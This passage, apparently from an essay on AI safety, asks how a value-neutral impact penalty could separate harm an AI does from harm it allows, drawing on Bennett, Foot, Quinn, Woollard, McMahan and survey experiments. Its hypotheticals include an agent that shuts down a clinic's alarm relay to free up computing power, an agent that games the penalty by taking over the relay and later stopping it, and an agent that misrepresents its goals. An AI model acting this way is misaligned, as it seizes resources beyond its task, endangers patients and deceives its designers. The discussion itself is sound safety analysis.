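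Bennett also changed the story so that Henry finds it very hard to keep still but forces himself to because he wants the explosion. Many people will now feel that Henry is making it happen. But the change also alters the result of Alan Donagan's test, which asks what would have happened if the agent had not exercised control. Henry would now have moved, and Bill would have lived. Bennett concluded that people use two ideas of allowing, his own and Donagan's, and are confident only when both give the same answer. This plausibly explains why the odd cases seem odd, but it doesn't help a programmer decide whether a robot that has ended up on someone's chest is causing harm or allowing it.

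Frances Howard-Snyder raises another objection. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor dead. A second assassin, Baxter, was watching and would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Sassan could have saved Victor only by turning his gun on Baxter. If 2 of Sassan's 100 possible movements would have done that, the average baseline gives him a penalty of 0.02 for the shooting, which is less than the jogger's penalty for failing to save the swimmer. This is the backup-AI problem again, which averaging over actions does not solve.

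Bennett replied that the relevant outcome is Victor's death at a particular moment. If Baxter would have killed Victor a second later, most of Sassan's other movements would have kept Victor alive past that moment, and the test correctly classifies Sassan as a killer. A program could do the same by recording when each harm occurs. But Howard-Snyder answered that the story can be adjusted so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same time. Bennett also cannot redescribe the outcome as Victor's being killed by Sassan, because the test was supposed to determine whether Sassan killed him.

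*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the problem to the assumption that an agent who does or allows a harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. Suppose Baxter stands behind a bulletproof shield, so Victor will die whatever Sassan does. Then $V(b)$ is 0 for every movement, and Sassan's penalty is 0 even if he shoots and kills Victor.

### Who decides how to count

A programmer can change the answers just by listing the same actions in more detail. Suppose the jogger's three rescuing movements are all throws of a life preserver, and the programmer divides each into a thousand throws of slightly different force. The list now has 3,097 entries, of which 3,000 save the swimmer. The penalty for standing by rises from 0.03 to 0.97, so standing by now counts as doing harm rather than allowing it.

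Bennett couldn't simply count the ways to move an arm, since there are infinitely many. He proposed giving two descriptions of a movement equal shares of the total if they are equally specific. Drifting northeast at 5 miles an hour and drifting southwest at 7 are equally specific if both descriptions allow the same margin of error in direction and speed. Under this rule, dividing one throw into a thousand more specific throws doesn't increase its share of the total.

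The rule depends on objective measures of space and time. Bennett doubted that anyone could apply it to colors, because there is no agreed way to tell whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue". He also admitted that it leaves out behavior that consists of directing one's thoughts. The rule fits a robot arm quite well, since an engineer can measure the arm's range of movement, but not an agent that acts by sending emails or running commands, because no one has a way to measure whether one email is as specific as another.

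Bennett was not sure he had the right measure, even for bodily movement. He compared three ways someone might leave an African village without a thousand dollars: suing to take the money away, canceling a payment that an accountant was about to make by mistake, and simply not giving. His test counts the lawsuit and the cancellation as doing harm, since each takes a fairly specific movement. But if the alternatives are uses of one's money instead of movements of one's body, canceling looks like another way of not giving. Bennett could not turn this into a general rule. He also considered measuring possibilities by how probable or difficult they are, but could not make either work to his satisfaction.

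A designer can make the choice explicit by giving each action $b$ a weight $w(b)$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\max\left(\sum_b w(b)\,V(b) - V(a),\ 0\right)$$

Equal weights give the average baseline, and putting all the weight on the null action gives the stepwise baseline. Bennett noticed the same connection between his test and Donagan's. Both cover the whole range of possible conduct, but Bennett's depends on how much of that range leads to the outcome, while Donagan's depends only on the point where the agent holds back. Putting all the weight on what a competent lifeguard would do gives the job-description baseline, which requires the rescue.

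The weights can therefore be free of values, as equal weights are, or they can contain an obligation. But neutral weights are not necessarily good. Under equal weights, merely giving a machine many more ways to rescue people would shift its classification from allowing deaths toward causing them.

### Tracing the harm back to its source

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot starts from the harm that occurred instead of the alternatives. She observes that people think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, as a coroner does when giving a cause of death. One can then ask who started that sequence. Someone who poisoned the victim's drink started the sequence, while someone who failed to save a victim of disease ordinarily did not.

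In its developed form, her account distinguishes four ways an agent can be related to a harmful sequence:

- **Initiating** it means setting it going.
- **Sustaining** it means keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- **Enabling** it means removing something that would have stopped it.
- **Forbearing to prevent** it means not stopping it when one could have.

Foot counts initiating or sustaining a harm as doing it, and enabling or forbearing to prevent a harm as allowing it. Her treatment of removed barriers is the most disputed part of this classification. In the dam example, opening the sluice in world B counts as initiating the flood, while standing idle in world A counts as forbearing to prevent it.

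This approach handles the Sassan case easily. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, points out that two sequences could have killed Victor and only Sassan's did. A program that traced events back from Victor's death would find a wound, a bullet and Sassan's finger on the trigger, but would never reach Baxter, who did not fire.

Tracing the sequence could also separate the two cases that the baselines treated alike. In Immobility 1, the program would trace back from the explosion to the closed circuit and then to the falling dust, without reaching anything Henry did. In the chest case, it would trace back from the suffocation to the pressure on the victim's lungs, and then directly to the weight of the agent's body. Since neither agent moves, the program could tell the cases apart only if it recorded pressures as well as movements.

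To run such a trace, the program would first need to identify the harm to trace. Woollard uses an example from Shelly Kagan in which a king stops his queen from choking while stabbing her in the thigh. She is better off overall, and she was already in danger of something worse, but the king inflicted a stab wound that she was not in danger of. A penalty based on her total welfare would miss this, so the program must track each harm separately.

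It would also need a record of what actually happened and what caused each event. A simulator can supply this in a gridworld. For an agent in a town or on the internet, somebody would have to reconstruct the record from incomplete evidence, perhaps after the harm had occurred.

The hardest requirement is a rule for deciding which conditions belong to the sequence and which are background. Oxygen is necessary for a fire, and so is the failure of every passer-by to put it out, but people would usually name neither as the cause. The program can't simply ignore everything that did not happen, because Foot counts an actor who fails to turn up as spoiling the performance.

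Theories of causation do not supply the missing rule. As Woollard explains, some define a cause as something without which the effect would not have occurred, and others as a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. On both definitions, the difference between a real cause and a background condition depends on what the inquirer finds interesting. Another approach is to check whether energy was transferred from the agent to the victim. This test is objective, but it often gives the wrong answer, because pulling a trigger may only release a spring that was already under tension.

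Quinn illustrated the difficulty with a man who has always fired up his elderly neighbor's furnace before it runs out of fuel, though he never promised to. One day he has to leave at once to save five friends, and the neighbor freezes to death. Quinn thought that the man plainly allows this death, but that Foot's account could not explain why, because no deadly sequence was under way before he left.

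Samuel Rickless, another philosopher, answered that the worsening weather and the neighbor's inability to light the furnace made up such a sequence, and that the man had been holding it off. Woollard agrees, and adds that it matters whether the man's conduct is part of the sequence, not whether the sequence began before he left. But she thinks Foot's account still needs to explain why the man's failure to light the furnace is not part of it. The same question would arise every time a program that ran the heating in the neighbor's building switched itself off.

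Foot does not expect an answer for every case. She describes a traveler in the desert with two enemies, one of whom bores a hole in his water barrel while the other fills it with brine. She accepts that nobody may be able to identify a single sequence of events that killed him, and suggests that some of the idea's indefiniteness may reflect real uncertainty in people's moral judgments. A philosopher can reasonably accept this, but a program has to return a number even when the answer is indefinite.

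### The most direct contribution

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) defends the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. In his account, an agent does harm if its most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. One contribution is more direct than another if the second explains the harm only by explaining the first.

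*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* gives the example of a mountain rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to a hospital and passes a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If the rescuer stops, the two men will die. The driving helps explain Charlie's death only because it explains why the rescuer did not free him. The failure to free him is the more direct contribution, so the rescuer allows the death. If the boulder were blocking the road and the rescuer pushed it toward Charlie to get past, the push would be the most direct contribution, so the rescuer would kill him.

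A program could search a graph that shows which facts explain which, looking for a fact about the agent's conduct with a path to the harm that contains no other such fact. It would then have to decide whether that fact is an action, but Quinn does not say what an action is. Bennett asked why failing to help should not count as one, and why pushing the boulder should not count as the absence of leaving it where it was. His invented verb "ose" raises the same problem.

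*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* suggests settling this with a counterfactual test applied to the agent's conduct instead of to the harm. If Sassan had not existed, he would not have pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. If he had stood by while Baxter fired, his contribution would have been not shooting Baxter. He would also not have shot Baxter if he had never existed, so this is an inaction.

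The combined rule looks like an improvement for designers. In the example of two agents who would each open the sluice in world B if the other did not, comparing outcomes gave both a penalty of zero. Under the combined rule, the program checks whether the agent would have opened the sluice if it had taken the null action. It would not have, so opening the sluice counts as doing harm even though the other agent would otherwise have opened it. But the rule still needs the null action to classify conduct, so the robot with the jerking arm remains a problem.

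### The train and the agent's purpose

Quinn added an exception that makes the answer depend on the agent's purpose. Suppose someone is riding a train toward a group of drowning people to save them, and he sees a person tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but lets it run on so that he can reach the group. Quinn holds that he kills the person on the track, although he doesn't act, because he is using the train's motion for his own purpose. He would not have killed the person if he had let the train run on for some other reason and would not have minded somebody else stopping it.

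This is why Quinn counts an object's action as well as the agent's own when looking for the most direct contribution. It also means that his definition can classify two passengers differently even if they sit in identical trains and both do nothing.

A designer could approximate Quinn's question with the agent's reward function. The program would compare the reward the agent can expect if the train keeps running with the reward it can expect if someone else stops the train. If stopping the train would lower the agent's expected reward, the train is serving the agent's purpose, and leaving it running counts as doing harm. The comparison uses the agent's goal but no information about what people value, so it does not violate neutrality.

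Quinn's test would help with the agent that is driving toward a red light and has no reason to brake under the stepwise baseline. The car is carrying the agent toward its reward at the end of the road, so the test counts letting the car continue as killing the pedestrian, which brings a penalty.

One difficulty is that the expected reward shows whether the agent benefits from the moving train, but Quinn's question is partly about why the agent left it running. An agent might benefit from the train and still have failed to stop it only because it was busy with another emergency. Another difficulty is that the reward function records what the designer wanted the agent to pursue, which may differ from what the trained agent pursues. Determining the agent's goals is a separate problem, and an agent that could misrepresent them would have a reason to appear indifferent to the train.

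### Giving the line weight

Once a program can separate harm done from harm allowed, the designer has to decide how much each should count. One way is to use two scaling factors:

$$\text{penalty} = \beta_D \cdot (\text{harm done}) + \beta_A \cdot (\text{harm allowed})$$

If $\beta_A$ is zero, the agent may prevent harm, but this penalty gives it no reason to. If $\beta_A$ is positive, the penalty pushes the agent to prevent harm when doing so requires little sacrifice. A designer who sets the two factors equal treats causing harm and failing to prevent it the same way. The formula also needs a measure of harm, and a value-neutral penalty can only use a substitute such as lost options.

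Bennett's position supports equal factors. He argued that once people see what his distinction amounts to, they will agree that it has no moral significance in itself. If someone is to blame for a disaster, they are no less to blame because most of their other options would have led to it too. He thought killing usually seems worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid. Someone banished *from* Liechtenstein can go almost anywhere, while someone banished *to* Liechtenstein has very little choice. Similarly, not pushing anyone into a river leaves nearly every option open, but rescuing a swimmer may mean getting wet, being late or risking one's life.

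Bennett held that people need not give up everything to help strangers. They may weigh their own losses, but they should weigh them equally whether they would be doing harm or allowing it. In the formula, the task reward that the agent would lose by helping represents those losses. If the agent can close the sluice in world A with one command and lose no reward, then on Bennett's view it has no better excuse for leaving the sluice open than it would have for opening it in world B.

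This argument depends on Bennett having found the right distinction. Sepielli's *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality* lays out the steps of the argument. Bennett holds that someone does harm when few of the movements open to them would lead to it, and allows harm when most would. He claims that acting in the first situation is no worse, other things being equal, than acting in the second, and infers that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Someone can agree that the number of alternatives is morally trivial but deny that it separates doing from allowing, and the Immobility and Sassan cases give grounds for denying this. Bennett himself wondered whether his distinction was the one people had in mind, because certain examples showed its neutrality so easily.

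Woollard (2010), in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, gives even Bennett's distinction some indirect importance. She considers harms that are mere by-products of someone's aim, such as a runner knocking an unbraked vehicle off a cliff while training. The vehicle will fall only if he takes his planned route, and a person planning with ordinary care should notice consequences that depend on the plan in this way. Most harms that a person merely allows would happen with or without the plan, and nobody can be expected to think of them all. Someone who does incidental harm has therefore usually planned carelessly, while someone who allows it usually has not. Because this argument rests on the limits of human attention, it gives no reason to set $\beta_D$ above $\beta_A$ for a planner that forecasts both kinds of harm equally well.

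### Rights against harm and rights to help

Foot treats the two kinds of harm differently because of rights. People have negative rights, which are rights to non-interference, and positive rights, which are rights to goods or services. Foot holds that interfering with someone typically requires more justification than withholding help. Interference breaks into an existing course of events and starts a new one, so it normally involves doing harm in her sense.

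Foot illustrates this with two rescues. In Rescue I, rescuers are driving to save five people from the incoming tide, and they have to pass by one person who needs help with some other danger. In Rescue II, the one person is trapped on a narrow road and will be safe if the rescuers stop, but they can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thinks they may leave the one to die in Rescue I but may not drive over him in Rescue II, although in both cases one person dies and five live.

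The two scaling factors can reproduce these answers. In Rescue I, the agent allows either one death or five, so it saves the five for any positive $\beta_A$. In Rescue II, the penalty is $\beta_D$ for driving on and $5\beta_A$ for stopping, so the agent stops only if $\beta_D$ is more than five times $\beta_A$.

However, a high ratio also makes the agent refuse to divert a runaway tram from five people toward one, even though Foot thinks it should divert the tram. She treats this as a special case because switching the points diverts an existing sequence of events instead of starting a new one. She says we may not start a flood to stop a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but we may divert a flood to an area where fewer would drown. A program that controlled several sluices would need a separate category for diverting an existing sequence.

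Foot also answers James Rachels, who used the case of the cousin in the bathtub to argue that killing is no worse than letting die. She agrees that leaving the boy to drown is as bad as pushing him under, because adults owe children special care, and charity also requires the rescue. But the two duties can be equally strong in this case without being equally strong in every case. The needs of the five override the duty to help in Rescue I, but not the duty not to kill in Rescue II. A single pair of scaling factors therefore won't fit every relationship. A machine that looks after children might need a much higher $\beta_A$ than one that carries boxes.

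Quinn agreed with Foot that negative rights are stronger, and tried to explain why by asking what it would mean for a person's body to belong to that person. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the refusal of the person trapped on the road in Rescue II would count only when his loss was greater than the others' gain. But that comparison would already rule out killing him, so his refusal would add nothing. His body would in effect belong to the community, to use as its overall interest required. For it to be his, his refusal must sometimes prevail even when others need his body more. Quinn also argued that positive rights cannot coherently take precedence over negative ones, so negative rights must take precedence.

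This argument concerns the victim's moral status, so it arguably applies equally to machines and humans. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports the moral philosopher Frances Kamm's point that a machine can violate that status just as a human can. Reasons based on the agent's point of view, such as what it is like to have killed someone, may not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn shows only that some rights must take precedence, not that negative rights must. One could instead favor children's rights over adults' rights, or rights over the upper half of the body over rights over the lower half. She thought these seemingly arbitrary divisions were no less justified than Quinn's, because he does not identify anything about negative rights that makes them especially worth respecting.

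Quinn could reply that a rule protecting only the upper half of the body would leave people with no authority over their legs, whereas negative rights cover the whole body. He could add that everyone can refrain from harming everyone else at the same time, while two drowning swimmers may both need the only rescuer. But these replies don't show how much stronger negative rights should be, and a designer needs a number. Quinn's argument requires that the person on the road can sometimes refuse when five lives depend on him, but leaves open whether he can still refuse when five thousand do.

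Taking Quinn's reason seriously also makes the penalty less neutral. Negative rights give people authority over their own bodies only if harming them is wrong unless they agree to it. If the prohibition applied whatever they wanted, their wishes would again make no difference. A penalty that followed this reasoning would have to stop applying when the person consented, and consent is information about what people want. The agent needs to know only what each person permits for their own body, but the physical sequence of events does not reveal it. A surgical robot makes the same incision with or without the patient's consent, and only the incision made without it violates the right that is supposed to justify the heavier penalty.

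## Removing a protection, and how moral judgment enters the classification

Consent is one fact that a record of physical movements leaves out, and ownership is another. Ownership seems to matter most in barrier cases, in which an agent removes something that was holding a harm back. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* includes four of them:

- A person leaps from a burning building. A firefighter has put a self-standing net below and gone to help elsewhere. The person's enemy takes the net away, and the person dies.
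- A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator. Five more patients arrive who will die without it, and the doctor unplugs the first patient to save them.
- An accountant misunderstands his client and is about to give a tenth of the client's income to save lives in a poor village. The client phones and stops the payment.
- An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls the lever that opens the trap door.

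The enemy and the person at the lever seem to kill, while the doctor and the client seem only to let people die. Yet all four act, and each affects the victim only by taking something away.

Many actions work by removing a barrier. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially this way. The sluice gate in world B holds back a river, so opening it also removes a barrier, even though it looked like a simple way to start a flood. If removing a barrier never counted as doing harm, a penalty on doing harm would not cover that flood.

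### Four ways to classify a removed barrier

Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm follows from something the agent did. The stepwise baseline gives the same result. If the enemy had taken the null action, the net would have caught the falling person, so the enemy receives the full penalty for the death. The client likewise receives the full penalty for every villager who dies after his phone call. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Quinn thought his account might need "special amendments" for withdrawals, but he never explained them.

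Samuel Rickless takes the opposite view. He follows Foot, who counts removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm, and he thinks the enemy's malice distorts people's judgment about the net. If a passer-by moved the net from under one person to save five others, Rickless argues, the passer-by would merely allow the one to die. He treats the gallows differently because, in his view, nothing threatened the man until someone pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a harmful sequence. A designer could make the same argument about the sluice. But a program would then need a rule for when a threat already exists, since the river was pressing on the gate all along, just as gravity was pulling on the man above the trap door.

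Other philosophers put barrier cases in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, except that it is worse when the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources. He argues that its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, whereas we can judge an ordinary killing without asking who owns what.

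Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third category enabling harm, and define it with two questions. Did the agent contribute to the harm by doing something? If so, does a complete causal process link that action to the harm? An agent does harm if both answers are yes, enables it if only the first is, and allows it if neither is. They think people should bear greater costs to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater costs to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. In the penalty formula, this adds a third scaling factor:

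$$\text{penalty} = \beta_D \cdot (\text{harm done}) + \beta_E \cdot (\text{harm enabled}) + \beta_A \cdot (\text{harm allowed}), \qquad \beta_D > \beta_E > \beta_A$$

Both questions concern physical causes, so a program could sort harms this way without information about values. But with a single $\beta_E$, the enemy who takes the net gets the same penalty per death as the client who keeps his own money.

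### McMahan's three questions

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that some removals do harm and others merely allow it. McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, looks for the "empirical criteria" that govern the two concepts, which is also what a programmer would need. He asks who provided the protection, whether it sustains itself, and whether it is already working. Let $P$ mean that the person removing the protection also provided it, $S$ that it is self-sustaining, and $O$ that it is already operating. Removing it merely allows harm if and only if

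$$P \wedge (\neg S \vee \neg O)$$

The agent must have provided the protection, and the protection must either still need something from the agent or not yet have started to work.

The enemy did not provide the net, so taking it away does harm. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he allows the death, because he provided the net and it has not yet caught anyone. The client's money has not reached the village, and the doctor's respirator, though already working, still uses the provider's resources, so withdrawing either one also counts as allowing harm. The test gives the intuitive answer in all these cases. It has more trouble with the gallows, because if the person at the lever owns the trap door, his property must keep holding the man up, and the test may classify the hanging as merely allowing a death.

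The test also has an odd consequence for an agent that has saved the valley. Suppose the agent closes the sluice in world A and uses its motor to keep holding the gate shut. If it later switches the motor off and the valley floods, it counts as merely allowing the flood, because it provided the protection and had to keep working to maintain it. If the gate had latched shut, reopening it would count as doing harm. A penalty on doing harm would therefore discourage the agent from undoing its rescue only once the rescue no longer depended on it.

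For McMahan, whether a protection is self-sustaining depends on who owns the resources it uses, as well as on whether anyone has to do anything more. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) points out that he also counts protection as needing more from its provider if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". For example, the agent might have wedged the gate shut with a steel bar that it now needs for another job. The bar holds without further effort, but on this reading the agent may still be withdrawing its own aid when it takes the bar back.

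The paper objects that resources properly belong to people who may rightfully use them. If so, McMahan classifies some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible, although he wanted a definition that did not depend on moral judgments. He had warned against the same mistake in the case of a mother who does not feed her infant. Many people say that she killed the child, but McMahan thinks they say this because she broke a duty, and that she let the child die. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson accepts that the classification depends on moral judgment. On her view, someone lets a patient die only if they have a right to behave as they do, so the mother did not let her child die, because she had no right to withhold food.

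*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* proposes a definition of letting something happen that uses no moral terms. People let something happen when they know they could prevent it by changing something, decide not to, and it happens as a result. Things then go as they would have if they had made no decision. This definition closely resembles the stepwise baseline. It counts withdrawing any working life support as causing death, no matter who owns the equipment.

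The drawback of this definition is that causing a death is often permissible. In one example, a machine supplies a dying patient with a drug to which his body has adapted. His doctors learn that in a few minutes he will fall into a coma and die without waking. If they switch the machine off, he will die of shock at the moment the coma would have begun. They would then cause his death, but the paper argues that it is unreasonable to forbid this, and it rejects the claim that killing is harder to justify than letting die. A designer can therefore use a neutral definition that covers withdrawn protection, but its defenders do not think it gives a reason to set $\beta_D$ above $\beta_A$.

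### What belongs to whom

Woollard explicitly builds ownership into her account. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains that Woollard asks whether a fact about the agent's behavior is part of the sequence leading to the harm or only a condition for it. Facts about a change or addition to the world can be part of a sequence, while facts about what is absent usually cannot.

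In her case Rock, a car with someone inside is rolling toward a cliff, and another person moves a rock that would have stopped it. This leads to the death only through the rock's absence, so the person who moved it allows the death. But if the victim owned the rock and had put it there to stop the car, its absence becomes part of the sequence leading to the death, and moving it does harm. The same applies if a third party owned the rock and had authorized its use to protect the victim, or if the victim had a claim to it based on something other than need.

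*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* uses the net to answer the objection about malice. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another burning building. He can take his own net from under a falling stranger, or take one that belongs to the stranger. The paper classifies taking his own net as allowing the stranger's death and taking the stranger's net as doing harm, although his motive is the same. The answer is less clear when he takes his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat, which many people would call murder. The paper suggests that they are responding to a separate distinction between acting and not acting.

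Woollard's account also depends on what people normally assume. If someone uses a device to suck the oxygen out of a room, the victim dies from an absence of oxygen. That absence counts as part of the harmful sequence because people assume that rooms contain oxygen. Blair objects that people would stop assuming this in a war zone where bombs regularly remove the oxygen. Setting off such a bomb would then count as merely allowing the deaths, which seems wrong. The problem may extend beyond unusual weapons, since even a stabbing kills by stopping blood from reaching the brain.

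A program could estimate what people take for granted by counting how often things happen, which requires no information about values. But an agent that cut off a service often enough would make outages normal, and its later shutdowns would count as allowing harm rather than causing it. The designer could prevent this by instead using what people are entitled to expect, but that would bring norms into the definition.

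### Can a program look up ownership?

Computers already keep records of who owns each file and which permissions each account has, and a program can read them without a theory of human values. These records also contain information that the transition probabilities lack, because two worlds can match in every action and outcome and still differ in who owns the net.

However, Woollard means more by ownership than an entry in a register. On her view, something belongs to me only if others may not take it without my consent and I don't have to give it up whenever someone else needs it more. She argues that people's bodies could not belong to them in this sense without both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it. She gives the distinction between doing and allowing harm moral weight because of this argument, which depends on rights.

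A designer could accept her argument and still give the program only the register. The program would then misclassify cases where the register differs from the actual rights. A stolen server may be registered to the thief, and an agent that has broken into a machine may be listed in its records as the administrator. McMahan's phrase "properly belong" excludes such cases only because "properly" is a moral or legal word.

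Permissions also record consent, so they fail the strict test of neutrality, but people can usually check them.

### One command, two servers

Suppose an AI agent is analyzing data for a research company. A clinic has patients with heart monitors at home, and a relay program passes the monitors' alarms to the nurses. The agent needs more computing capacity, so it stops the relay. That night a patient's heart fails, no alarm reaches the nurses, and the patient dies.

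In one version, the relay runs on the company's server, where the agent set it up as a favor to the clinic. In the other, the relay runs on the clinic's server, which the agent can use because it does maintenance there. The agent sends the same command in both versions, with the same result.

| Account | The company's server | The clinic's server |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided penalty with stepwise baseline | Full penalty | Full penalty |
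| Bennett and Quinn | Doing | Doing |
| Rickless | Allowing | Allowing |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling | Enabling |
| McMahan | Allowing | Doing |
| Woollard | Allowing | Doing |
| Hanser | Preventing a rescue, equivalent to allowing | Preventing a rescue, worse than allowing |

The agent owns nothing, so its "own" resources are the company's. McMahan can accommodate this, since he allows one person to act on another's behalf. The clinic fits Woollard's description of a third party that has authorized a barrier to protect the victim.

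The server's records omit much that could affect how the shutdown is classified. If the company had promised to run the relay for a year, the clinic and its patients might have a claim that did not rest on need, and under Woollard's account the shutdown could count as doing harm on either server. If the company had promised nothing, but the clinic had thrown out its old pagers because the relay always worked, someone would have to decide whether relying on a favor creates a claim to it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Woollard's view that, for designers and users of machines, the distinction depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

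An agent that is penalized more for doing harm than for allowing it could also exploit the rule. It could offer to move the clinic's relay to the company's server, which harms nobody, and stop the relay a week later. Stopping it would then count as withdrawing the agent's own aid, which carries the smaller penalty for allowing harm. To prevent this, the program would have to record that the agent's relay replaced one the clinic already had. The same issue arose with the lifeguard AI, which replaced a human.

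### How people classify these cases

Experiments on ordinary usage give some evidence about whether people distinguish doing from allowing before or after they make a moral judgment. *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to see morally bad behavior as doing than as allowing. *What counts as killing and what as letting die?* describes one of their comparisons, in which two doctors behave in the same way and a homeless patient dies in each case. Half of the participants read about a doctor who cared about the patient's dignity, and the other half about one who despised the patient and wanted to save time and hospital resources. Participants who condemned euthanasia were more likely to say that the doctor ended the patient's life.

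*Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) reports three online experiments that tested barrier cases, each with 240 people in the United States. Each person read one of eight stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. John either pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping, or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. In the culpable versions, John knows that Tom will be hurt and could avoid this without giving anything up. In the innocent versions, he does not know and nobody could expect him to.

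In the first experiment, participants chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. Each cell gives the result for the culpable version, then for the innocent one.

| What John does | "Doing", with two answers offered | "Enabling", with three answers offered | Should compensate Tom |
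|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83%, 57% | 13%, 53% | 6.17, 4.87 |
| Does not block the cart | 10%, 7% | 20%, 17% | 4.27, 2.63 |
| Puts down a rock that traps Tom | 60%, 40% | 53%, 77% | 6.00, 2.60 |
| Removes the rock that would have stopped the cart | 63%, 20% | 37%, 63% | 5.87, 2.50 |

The share of people who say John does harm by removing the rock falls from 63 to 20 percent between the two versions, even though the rock, the cart and John's movements are the same in both. The share falls less for pushing the cart, but the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that barrier cases are especially sensitive to blame.

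Barry and colleagues conclude that enabling is a category of its own because "enabling" was the most common answer in all four barrier stories. But in the culpable version of removing the rock, it led by only one response, with the 30 participants split almost evenly among the three answers. "Enabling" was also the most common answer when John innocently pushed the cart, although pushing is a standard example of doing harm. Some participants may therefore have used the word to mean that John was involved but not much to blame.

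The compensation ratings suggest setting $\beta_E$ close to $\beta_D$. People rated removing a barrier about as high as pushing the cart when John knew what would happen, and about as low as standing by when he did not. An agent that is penalized for the harms it forecasts is always in the position of John when he knew. But these ratings concern what John owes Tom afterwards, and people might answer differently if asked how much good would justify removing the rock.

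In *How do people use 'killing', 'letting die' and related bioethical concepts?* (2020), David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues asked 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople to each consider three end-of-life cases. In one, a doctor does not put a patient on a ventilator; in another, the doctor takes a patient off one; and in the third, the doctor injects a lethal substance. Half of the participants were told that the patient had consented, and the other half that the patient objected. Participants said whether the doctor "ended the patient's life" or "allowed the patient's life to end", and whether the doctor or the illness caused the death.

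The main result, as reproduced on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2022), is that when the patient wished to die, people treated the illness as the cause and the doctor as allowing the death. When the patient did not wish to die, they treated the doctor as the cause and said the doctor ended the patient's life. This happened both when the doctor withheld treatment and when the doctor gave a lethal injection. Hannikainen, Monasterio-Astobiza and Rodríguez-Arias (2020) contrast two theories of what "killing" and "letting die" mean. On the "commissive" theory, people use "killing" for deaths caused by actions and "letting die" for deaths caused by omissions. On the "deontic" theory, they use "killing" when the death results from a breach of the doctor's duty, which depends on what the patient wants. The effect of the patient's wishes fits the deontic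 theory better.

One possible explanation is that moral judgment affects the classification by selecting the default, much like a choice of baseline. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* connects effects of this kind to the alternative possibilities that people consider relevant. The weighted version of Bennett's test can represent this. If the patient wants the ventilator, people may give nearly all the weight to continuing treatment, so the penalty for stopping it is close to 1. If the patient has refused it, they may give nearly all the weight to stopping, and the penalty falls to about 0.

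### What these results leave open

These studies of how people use certain words make it unlikely that a neutral definition could match ordinary usage in every case, but they don't show that no neutral definition exists. Barry and Øverland's two questions contain no moral terms, and neither does the definition in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*. A program could apply either one consistently, even in cases where half of the public would disagree with the result.

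The influence of moral judgment also has limits. When John simply failed to block the cart, at least 90 percent of people called it allowing harm, whether or not he knew about Tom. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they classified it as a killing. Time order is not a moral feature, so at least part of the classification comes from something other than moral judgment.

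The classification can also influence the moral judgment. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between actions and omissions affects moral judgment mainly because people see actions as causes. If people first use non-moral ideas about causation and then adjust them when they want to blame someone, a programmer might be able to copy the first step without the adjustment.

The wording of a problem can also affect judgments. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a plan against a disease expected to kill 600. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When descriptions of the same plans gave the number of deaths, only 22 percent preferred the certain option. The wording had changed the baseline from which people counted gains and losses.

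Frances Kamm replied that the distinction between doing and allowing does not depend on wording in this way, because the right baseline is usually what would happen if the agent did not intervene. The philosopher Colombo objected that Kamm was already assuming a particular account of the distinction. Colombo suggests treating it as a rule of thumb that is reliable in standard cases and less so in unusual ones. The cart experiments fit this view fairly well, since people agreed about John standing by but disagreed about the rocks.

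### Language models and omissions

A designer who can't write the definition down might train a language model to apply it. The studies above suggest that a model trained on human descriptions would learn part of human morality along with the causal distinction. If people call withdrawing a ventilator killing when the patient wanted to stay on it, their use of "killing" depends partly on consent and duty. A model that learned this usage would be a poor backup for an agent whose own training had taught it the wrong values.

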